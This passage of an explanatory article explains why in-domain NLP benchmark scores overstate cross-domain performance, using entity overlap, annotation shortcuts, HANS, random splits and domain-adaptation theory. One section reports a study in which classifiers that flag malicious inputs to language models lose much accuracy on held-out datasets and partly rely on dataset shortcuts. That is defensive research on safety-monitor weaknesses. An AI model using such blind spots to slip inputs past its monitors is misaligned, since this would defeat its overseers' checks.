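# Why in-domain benchmarks overstate how well language models generalise, and how cross-domain test sets expose the gap

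## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four components: a learning problem, which fixes what the model has to predict; a dataset split into training and evaluation parts; a metric, which turns right and wrong answers into a score; and a public ranking of models by that score. People mostly quote only the score, but the conclusions it supports depend on the other components, above all on where the evaluation data came from.

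### Two tasks and a score

Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Their learning problem is often a labelling task, and two such tasks recur in research on domains.

Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and assigning each a type. In "Angela Merkel visited Siemens in Munich", the correct labels are *person* for Angela Merkel, *organisation* for Siemens and *location* for Munich. Relation classification means identifying the relation that a sentence expresses between two marked entities. If Warsaw and Poland are marked in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the answer is *capital of*. The categories that a model may assign are its label set.

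Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a good enough metric when every example has exactly one right answer. It works badly for named entity recognition (NER) because most words in a text belong to no name, so a model that marked nothing would still get most words right. Researchers instead use F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's marked names that are correct) with recall (the share of the true names that the model found). Under the usual strict rule, a name counts as correct only if its boundaries and type both match the annotator's.

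Suppose a model reads the Merkel sentence, labels Angela Merkel a person, labels Siemens a person too, and overlooks Munich. It marked two names and got one right, so its precision is 1/2. The sentence has three names and the model found one of them, so its recall is 1/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}}{\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}} = 0.4$$

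Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and report it as 40. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model gains little by marking only the one name it is sure of or by marking every capitalised word.

### The split and the assumption behind it

A dataset usually begins as a single collection of labelled examples, such as several thousand sentences from a newswire. The researcher shuffles the examples and splits them into three sets. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training set. The researcher uses the development set (also called the validation set) to make choices that the algorithm does not make itself, such as how long to train or which of several versions to keep. Once those choices are final, the researcher uses the test set for the first time, to compute the score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning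 Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

The trick works because the test sentences are a sample. Nobody cares about those particular sentences; the point is to estimate how the model would do on all the sentences that could have been in their place. Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label, and let the penalty $\ell$ be 0 for a right answer from the model $f$ and 1 for a wrong one. The average error on $n$ test examples, and the quantity it is supposed to estimate, are

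$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(x), y\big)\big].$$

Here $P(x, y)$ is the joint distribution, which gives the probability that a text $x$ occurs with a label $y$. The risk $R(f)$ is the model's average error over unlimited new examples drawn from $P$.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, $\hat{R}$ can stand in for $R$ only if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. There must also be enough examples. A model with 84% accuracy on 1,000 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±2.3 percentage points, which narrows to about ±0.7 points on 10,000 examples.

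A test set can give a sound estimate of a model's errors regardless of where the training data came from. For example, a test set of medical abstracts can estimate a model's errors on medical abstracts even if the model trained on news. A random split also ensures that the training and test data share a distribution, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write as $P_{tr}(X,Y) = P_{te}(X,Y)$ in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A score on a random split therefore estimates performance on new examples from the same source as the training data, and there is no mathematical basis for extending that estimate to other sources.

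In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested whether scores on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, hold for new questions from the same source. In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by selecting a stretch of its text. Miller and colleagues repeated the original procedure on fresh articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages, hired crowdworkers under nearly the same instructions, and ran over 100 submitted models on the resulting test set. The new scores differed from the old by 1.5 F1 points on average. (F1 here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer, so its values are not comparable with F1 in named entity recognition.) The old scores were therefore good estimates of performance on new Wikipedia questions, even though researchers had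 been competing on the same test set for almost four years and might have tuned their models to its quirks.

They then ran the same procedure on other text. On *New York Times* articles the models lost 3.8 points on average, on Reddit posts 14.0 and on Amazon product reviews 17.4. The new questions were not much harder in themselves: the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions on each set, and their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. The sizes of the models' losses belong to systems of 2020 and earlier, such as BERT and XLNet. The design is still instructive, because it separates causes that a bare drop in score mixes together. With $S$ for the old test set, $S'$ for a new one, $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions behind them, and $L$ for a model's loss,

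$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ is the bias from years of tuning against one test set, $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the effect of changing the source, and $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is the sampling error in the new test set. On the new Wikipedia set, where $D$ and $D'$ are close to identical, the sum of the three terms was small, so years of tuning had introduced little bias. Sampling error was also small, with confidence intervals of about ±0.6 points. The change of source therefore accounts for most of the loss on Reddit and Amazon.

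### Domains, and four ways for data to change

A domain is, roughly, a body of text with a common source, topic or genre, such as Wikipedia, Reddit, Amazon reviews, Reuters news or biomedical abstracts. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (natural language processing), Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of papers and concluded that the term has no precise definition; in practice it covers collections of text that differ in topic or style.

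The source domain supplies the main training data, and the target domain is where the model is meant to work. An in-domain test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data, while a cross-domain test uses examples from another domain. A model's generalisation gap is its in-domain score minus its cross-domain score. (Miller and colleagues use this name for something much narrower, the sampling term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$.) A cross-domain test is one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which is any test whose examples come from a different probability distribution than the training data.

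Distributions can differ in several ways. The joint distribution factorises as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often a text appears and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for that text. Either factor can change, and so can the overall frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, or the set of labels.

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text | $P(x)$ | The training text has "Merkel arrived in Paris on Tuesday" and the test text has "omg merkel is in paris". Both name a person and a location, but the test sentence has no capitals. |
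| The label frequencies | $P(y)$ | "The zip broke within a week" is a negative review on any site. One review in ten is negative on a shop's own pages, and nine in ten on a complaints board. |
| The labelling rule | $P(y \mid x)$ | "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. |
| The label set | the values $y$ can take | "Aspirin inhibits cyclooxygenase" contains nothing to mark if the types are person, organisation and location. It contains two names if they are chemical and enzyme. |

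In what statisticians call covariate shift, only the text changes, and the right label for any given sentence stays the same. A model that had learned the labelling rule would lose no accuracy, but one that had relied on capital letters to spot names would lose a good deal. When the label frequencies change, a model that has learned to guess "positive" in doubtful cases guesses wrong more often, even though the meaning of every sentence is the same.

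A change in the labelling rule is harder to deal with. Hupkes and colleagues, who give the mascara example, point out that if the same input has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation. They resolve this by adding the domain to the input, as in "mascara review: it doesn't run". The labels then no longer contradict each other, and the change is in the text instead.

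A new label set causes a more basic problem, because a classifier with three fixed outputs cannot predict a label outside them, such as "enzyme". Label sets often differ between domains in named entity recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song et al., 2023) contrasts the persons and locations in news articles with the chemicals and symptoms in biomedical text.

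Papers don't use the names for these changes consistently. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in $P(y \mid x)$, but many statisticians use it for a change in $P(y)$. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses "label distribution shifts" for changes in $P(y)$. The changes can also occur together. Hupkes and colleagues classify a change of domain as covariate shift as long as the task stays the same, but they acknowledge that a new domain can accidentally alter the labelling rule.

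### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The model described so far has one training set, but modern language models learn in at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text. There are then two common ways to apply it to a task such as NER.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and describes the task in the model's input. A zero-shot prompt gives only an instruction, such as to list the people, organisations and locations in a sentence. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples before the sentence.

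"Few-shot" also describes a test format. In an N-way K-shot test, the model chooses among N new categories after seeing K labelled examples of each. For example, a 5-way 1-shot test of relation classification gives the model one example sentence for each of five unfamiliar relations. The model must then identify which of the five a new sentence states. Random guessing scores 20%. FewRel 2.0, a cross-domain test of relation classification, uses the N-way K-shot format.

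The meaning of "in-domain" depends on whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted. A fine-tuned model has a clear source domain, its labelled training data. With a prompted model, test data can only be compared with the pretraining text, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that claim a difference between training and test data without checking it, and they found that the share of such studies was growing.

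### Cross-domain tests among other OOD tests

The GenBench taxonomy, developed by Hupkes and colleagues, classifies generalisation tests along five axes: the motive for the test, the type of generalisation it targets, the kind of distribution shift, the origin of that shift, and the stages of training and testing between which it occurs. They applied it to 619 experiments in 449 papers and identified six types of generalisation: cross-domain, cross-task, cross-language, compositional, structural, and robustness, meaning that the model does not rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Cross-domain tests were the most common, at more than 30% of the studies.

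Compositional tests recombine familiar parts. In SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, a model that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" has to carry out "jump twice". Structural tests check whether a model handles new grammatical forms, regardless of their meaning. Temporal tests use training text from one period and test text from another. Hupkes and colleagues treat them as related to cross-domain tests, which seems right because last year's news and this year's differ in topic and vocabulary, much as two newspapers do.

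In an adversarial test, a person or a program alters an input until the model fails, for example by turning "place" into "plcae", while the correct answer stays the same. Li and colleagues group these tests with cross-domain tests and tests that remove known biases from a dataset, because all three change $P(x)$. They also explain why the results are not directly comparable. For cross-domain and debiased data, researchers report how far the ordinary metric falls. For adversarial examples, they usually report the share of inputs on which the attack succeeded, because the examples exist only where the model went wrong. Li and colleagues doubt that these examples represent realistic use well, since many are text that hardly anyone would write.

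Cross-domain tests mostly use text that people wrote for their own purposes. CrossNER, for example, tests how well NER models transfer from news to more specialised subjects. A drop on such a test is therefore relevant to situations that users may meet, but the comparison is less controlled, because two existing datasets seldom differ only in their text. Miller and colleagues list other things that tend to vary between question-answering datasets, including how the questions were collected, the interface and the pool of crowdworkers. They also note that human performance on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a dataset built on news articles, differs by 10 F1 points. If people's scores differ that much between two datasets, a similar drop in a model's score is weak evidence that the model in particular has failed to generalise.

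## Why does an in-domain score overstate generalisation?

A score on a random split tends to overestimate how well a model will do on other sources, because training and test examples from one source share much more than the task. The same people and companies appear in both sets, the annotators' habits affect both, and sentences from one article can be divided between them. A model can use all of these similarities to score higher on an in-domain test, but any of them may be missing from a new domain.

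### Names the model has already seen

News articles often mention the same people and places, so many names in a news test set also occur in the training set. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) measured how much this overlap helps. They used seven collections of labelled English text, from newswire and broadcasts to weblogs and Twitter, and reduced the labels to person, location and organisation. They trained three systems of the time on each collection. Stanford NER and CRFSuite label words using features such as capitalisation, prefixes and neighbouring words, while SENNA is an early neural network.

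A name in the test set counts as seen if the same string occurs as a name in the training data. The share of unseen names ranged from 35% in one test set of CoNLL, a collection of Reuters articles, to 93% in UMBC, a small Twitter corpus. Stanford NER did far better on the seen names:

| Test set | Unseen names | F1 on seen names | F1 on unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL test B (Reuters news) | 50% | 95.1 | 82.7 |
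| ACE newswire | 45% | 80.8 | 34.9 |
| MUC 7 test (newswire) | 72% | 95.1 | 46.5 |
| ACE weblogs | 85% | 86.1 | 21.1 |
| UMBC (Twitter) | 93% | 70.0 | 21.1 |

These scores cover only the true names and leave out false alarms on other words, so they are not comparable with ordinary F1. The UMBC figure for seen names is based on only 13 names. The difference between seen and unseen names, averaged over all the test sets, was 36 points for Stanford NER and 29 for CRFSuite, mostly because of recall.

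Augenstein and colleagues also built a program that only looks names up. It stores every name in the training set with its most frequent label and marks the longest match it finds in the test text. Although it does not use context, it reached an F1 of 45.1 on CoNLL's first test set, compared with 9.9 on UMBC.

Some simple arithmetic shows how repeated names raise a score. If $s$ is the share of test names that are seen, a system's recall is

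$$\text{recall} = s\,r_{\text{seen}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{unseen}}.$$

On CoNLL test B, Stanford NER found 94.1% of the seen names and 79.1% of the unseen ones. Half the names in that test set are seen, so overall recall is about 86.6%. If only 7% were seen, as in UMBC, and both rates stayed the same, recall would fall by about six points, to 80.1%.

The two rates also change in a new domain. When the researchers trained Stanford NER on the newswire part of OntoNotes, the largest corpus in the study, and tested it on UMBC, its recall was 27.5%. On the ACE broadcast news, it found nothing and scored an F1 of 0. The names in that corpus are all in lower case, whereas those in the OntoNotes newswire begin with capitals. Capital letters are an excellent guide to names in edited news, so an in-domain test doesn't penalise a model for relying on them.

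Names seen in training also lose most of their advantage over unseen names when the training and test data come from different domains. Stanford NER's average F1 on seen names was 83.8 when it trained on the same corpus as the test and 54.4 when it trained on OntoNotes newswire. On unseen names, the averages were about 48 and 51. The comparison is rough because many of the corpora are tiny, so a model trained on one of them has little to learn from. Annotation guidelines also differ between corpora, so some of the loss comes from the labels rather than the text. The results still suggest that having seen a name in training helps less in a new domain.

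The overlap varies widely by genre. Names from OntoNotes newswire made up 35% to 57% of the name mentions in the three other news corpora, while names from one Twitter corpus made up 3% to 16% of the mentions in another. Augenstein and colleagues found that the lookup program's score predicted the trained systems' scores fairly well both within and across domains, so it offers an easy way to check whether a training corpus suits a new domain. The exact figures come from systems that predate large pretrained models, but the split between seen and unseen names can be applied to any model with a known training set.

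### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training source but is not part of the task. Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

To build SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and for the contradiction a worker wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. Negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and many workers used it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call such patterns annotation artefacts. They trained a simple classifier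 on the hypotheses alone, and it predicted the labels well even though it could not do the task without seeing the premises. A test set written by the same crowdworkers has the same artefacts, so a model can raise its score by learning them.

These patterns are still in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest cues for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model of SNLI. Product-of-Experts training gives less weight to examples that such a model can already solve. This correction changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. The in-domain score therefore barely reflects a change in training meant to alter what the model relies on.

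Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also work on data from GPT-4 and other models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on another model's data than on SNLI, perhaps because the models produce similar wording patterns. A researcher who tested on a second machine-written dataset could therefore mistake a shared artefact for generalisation.

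#### How HANS tests for shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. They worked with MNLI, a training set of 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres, and guessed that models might use three rules of thumb, each of which answers "entailment" whenever its condition holds:

| Rule of thumb | Condition | A case where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
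|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

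Every constituent case is also a subsequence case, and every subsequence case also has full word overlap. The overlap rule gives the right answer in 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to, and the subsequence and constituent rules each do so in 95% of theirs. About half of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule have a negation in the premise, so a model could keep that rule and handle those pairs with a second shortcut based on negation.

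HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set in which each rule gives the right answer for half the examples. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. They chose the vocabulary so that a model could not infer the answer from plausibility, since doctors can pay actors and actors can pay doctors. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training set, so that a failure would not just reflect an unfamiliar verb.

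They then tested four models that had trained on MNLI. The best was BERT, a pretrained model that was state of the art in 2019, with 84% accuracy on the MNLI test set. It scored between 95% and 99% on the half of HANS where the rules are right, but only between 4% and 16% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. It misclassified every pair in which swapping the subject and object changed the meaning, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". The other three models did about as badly or worse.

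One possible explanation is that HANS is hard. Crowdworkers scored 76% on it, against 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. However, their mistakes did not follow the rules of thumb, since they scored about the same where the answer was entailment (75%) as where it wasn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

The researchers also retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples from the same templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% (rounded), while its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the in-domain test barely distinguishes the two versions. Even models with the same training data and equal in-domain scores can differ widely on HANS. The retraining result also shows that BERT was probably capable of the task, but MNLI had provided too little training signal for it to learn how word order affects meaning.

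Some of the improvement was specific to the templates. A separate test set used comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis. The extra training raised accuracy on the misleading cases in this set from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

HANS shows that a model relies on a shortcut, but it can't show how much accuracy the model loses in ordinary use as a result. Its sentences are artificial, and the shortcuts it tests fail in them far more often than in MNLI. The loss in a real target domain depends on how often the shortcut fails there.

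### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Take a task with two labels and a cue that agrees with the correct label in 95% of source examples but only 60% of target examples. One classifier follows the cue and ignores everything else. Another has learned the task itself, apart from errors on 5% of examples that have nothing to do with the cue. On 2,000 examples from each domain, they give the following numbers of right answers:

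| | Source, cue right (1,900) | Source, cue wrong (100) | Source score | Target, cue right (1,200) | Target, cue wrong (800) | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 1,200 | 0 | 60% |
| Has learned the task | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 1,140 | 760 | 95% |

Both models score 95% on the source domain, so in-domain scores can't tell them apart, even with a larger test set. The models fail on different examples, and a researcher who already suspected the cue could pick out the 100 cases where it is wrong. HANS does this for three particular cues, but researchers can't do it for cues they haven't thought of.

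More generally, let $q$ be the share of examples in which the cue is right, $a$ a model's accuracy on those examples and $d$ its accuracy on the rest. Its score is $qa + (1-q)d$. If $a$ and $d$ are the same in both domains, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = (q_S - q_T)(a - d),$$

where $q_S$ and $q_T$ are the values of $q$ in the source and target domains. The first factor is a fact about the two domains, and the second measures how much the model depends on the cue. For the cue follower the gap is $0.35 \times 1$, or 35 points. For the classifier that has learned the task it is zero.

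Most models probably fall somewhere between the two. A model with $a = 0.98$ and $d = 0.50$ would score 95.6% on the source domain, slightly better than either classifier in the table, and 78.8% on the target domain. The cue fails on only 5% of the source examples, so improving $d$ by ten points adds just half a point to the source score, which may be why training tends to leave shortcuts in place. The same improvement adds four points in the target domain, but the learning algorithm has no access to target data.

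### Near neighbours on both sides of the split

Randomly assigning individual sentences to the training and test sets creates another kind of overlap. A report on a cricket match has many lines that differ only in the players' names and scores, and some of them end up in the training set and others in the test set. The standard estimate of a model's error requires independent examples, which these are not. A model can get a test sentence right because the sentence closely resembles one in the training set, without having learned anything that would help with a report on another subject.

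In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with harder ones on seven tasks. In one, they trained on short sentences and tested on long ones. In another, which they call an adversarial split, they tested on a randomly chosen example and its nearest neighbours in the data. This split leaves the text unchanged, unlike the adversarial tests that change "place" to "plcae". They also tested on new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from the following day.

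They report most results as error reductions. If random guessing has accuracy $p_b$ and the model has accuracy $p$, the error reduction is $(p - p_b)/(1 - p_b)$, which is 0 for a model that only matches guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on) | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Spotting whether two words have changed places | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
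| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

In the task on swapped words, a simple classifier using BERT's sentence representations had an estimated accuracy of about 90% on the random split and 73% on the new sample, assuming that guessing is right half the time. The random split overstated performance in all seven tasks. The adversarial split was closer on average but still overstated performance in four, so near neighbours cannot be the whole explanation.

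A random split can also give a higher score to the model that does worse on new data. Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer, which takes neighbouring tags into account, from their part-of-speech tagger. The score on the random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, while the score on the new sample rose from 0.927 to 0.930.

Miller and colleagues' models lost only 1.5 F1 points on new Wikipedia questions, probably because the new sample still came from Wikipedia. Søgaard and colleagues instead moved from the *Wall Street Journal* to the Xinhua news agency, and from one collection of books to another. They regard these as samples of the same domain, since any user would expect a tagger that works on one newspaper to work on the next. As evidence, they report that a simple classifier could tell the original tagging data from the new sample with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for two sections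 of the original corpus. Their experiment is therefore not a cross-domain test in the usual sense. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because a fairly small change of source was enough to make the random split's estimate too high.

### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a low error in one domain implies about the error in another. Their best-known result is an upper bound for tasks with two labels. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a learning method could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. With unlimited data, so that sampling error plays no part, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

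$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error that an in-domain test estimates.

The second term is the divergence between the domains. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, one can ask how often they disagree on source text and how often on target text. The divergence term is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs:

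$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{S}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big] - \Pr_{T}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]\Big|.$$

The distance between the source and target domains depends only on their text, not the labels. It is large if two classifiers can make almost the same predictions on the source domain but often disagree on the target domain.

The last term is $\lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')]$, the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. If the labelling rule changes, as with "it doesn't run", no classifier given only the text can be right in both domains, so $\lambda$ is large and a low source error cannot be used to predict the target error.

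To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h \ne h^*]$. By definition, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the divergence term. On the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_S[h \ne h^*] \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining the three steps gives the bound.

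Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that follows the 95% cue, one that has learned the task to 95% accuracy, and a perfect one. The perfect classifier has no errors in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. The cue follower disagrees with it on 5% of source examples and 40% of target examples. No other pair's disagreement changes more between domains, so the divergence term is 0.35. The bound on the target error is therefore $0.05 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.40$ for both imperfect classifiers. The cue follower's target error is 0.40, but the other classifier's is 0.05. The bound shows that a gap is possible but doesn't predict its size, because divergence and $\lambda$ depend on the domains and the set of possible classifiers, not on which classifier the training produced.

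It's also hard to get a useful number out of the bound. Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly. The divergence term can be estimated from unlabelled text by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains both that classifier and one that always gives the same answer, and the trained classifier is right with probability $\alpha$ on an equal mix of the two domains, the divergence term is at least $2\alpha - 1$. For a two-label task, the 69% accuracy that Søgaard and colleagues report would make the term at least 0.38. Their 64% for two sections of one corpus would make it at least 0.28, so the bound would allow the error to rise by at least 28 points between those sections, which is too loose to be of much use. With a large neural network, $\mathcal{H}$ is so rich that the term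 can approach its maximum of 1, and the bound then places no real limit on the target error.

Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, gives a variant with terms that are easier to interpret. It replaces the divergence with the total variation distance between the two text distributions, and $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two labelling rules. The first term corresponds to $P(x)$ and the second to $P(y \mid x)$, the two factors of the joint distribution. This variant is also only an upper limit, so the size of a gap still has to be measured.

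### Holding out whole datasets

One way to measure the overstatement is to change what the train-test split holds out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper, does this for classifiers that label inputs to a language model as malicious or benign. It combines 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers are logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of features and turn it into a probability. Their features are activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the input.

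The usual evaluation is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the examples from all the datasets, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out.

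His main metric is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of malicious inputs a classifier catches against the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means it put 0.4% of malicious and benign pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% on the held-out datasets, about 22 times the rate. Ordinary held-out test sets from the same sources as the training data gave an AUC of 0.997, so they did not reveal the drop either.

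Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models. All three had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99, but the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The gaps also varied between datasets. For the six datasets with official test sets, he compared accuracy with and without the dataset's own training examples. The differences ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, although the two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples. Which datasets were difficult also depended on the model. Classifiers based on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the examples in one held-out dataset, while those based on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

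The classifiers may have learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the 17 contain only malicious inputs and five contain only benign ones, so knowing which dataset an input came from is often enough to label it. Another classifier could identify an example's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy, so this information was available. However, single-class datasets do not explain the whole effect, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

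Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, which are often easier to interpret. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing from the training data, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

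A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative value means its weight depends on one particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and were counted as shortcuts, though other reasonable cut-offs give between 7 and 28.

Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, which changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest loss came from deleting the directions in the activations that best identify the datasets, whereas deleting random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps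 to identify malicious inputs, so it would be difficult to remove the dataset information without making malicious inputs harder to detect.

The 8.4-point gap depends partly on how the AUC was calculated and which datasets were used. The AUC for held-out datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and it may be slightly too low if their scores are on different scales. The choice of datasets matters more. Each dataset stands in for a domain, and if several were collected in similar ways, holding out one leaves similar data in the training set. In that case, as Fomin notes, the measured gap is smaller than the one users would encounter. If the datasets are a poor match for the inputs a deployed classifier receives, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

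## What goes wrong when the labels change as well as the text?

Fomin's datasets all used the same two labels, malicious and benign, so a classifier trained on some of them could at least give a valid answer on the others. NER datasets rarely share the same labels. Moving from news to biomedical text usually brings a label-set change, meaning that the training and test categories differ in number, level of detail or definition. This can lower a model's score even when the text itself isn't difficult for it.

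### Why a classifier cannot name a new category

A fine-tuned NER model usually has two parts. An encoder such as BERT turns each word and its context into a vector $h$, which has 768 numbers in the standard-sized BERT. An output layer stores one weight vector $w_k$ for each of the $K$ labels in the training data and computes a probability for each label:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j \cdot h}}.$$

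A tagging model's probabilities for each word add up to 1 over its training labels. A model trained on news has no weight vector for the label "enzyme", so it can't give "cyclooxygenase" even a low probability of being an enzyme. The best label it has is O, which marks words outside any name, and the scorer counts an enzyme labelled O as missed.

The most direct remedy is to replace the output layer with a randomly initialised one for the new labels, then train the model on labelled sentences from the target domain. The encoder keeps much of what it learned from the source domain. However, the score now measures how well the model adapts to the target domain using labelled examples, rather than how well it generalises without them.

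In label mapping, the researcher writes a table that translates the model's labels into the test set's, such as "politician" into "person", so the model needs no further training. This works only if each source label fits inside a single target label, so a table can't divide a model's "person" predictions into politicians and scientists.

A third approach drops the output layer and compares new words with labelled examples. In a prototypical network, the encoder $f$ turns the example words $S_k$ for each category into vectors and averages them to get a prototype $z_k$. A new word $x$ receives the label of the nearest prototype:

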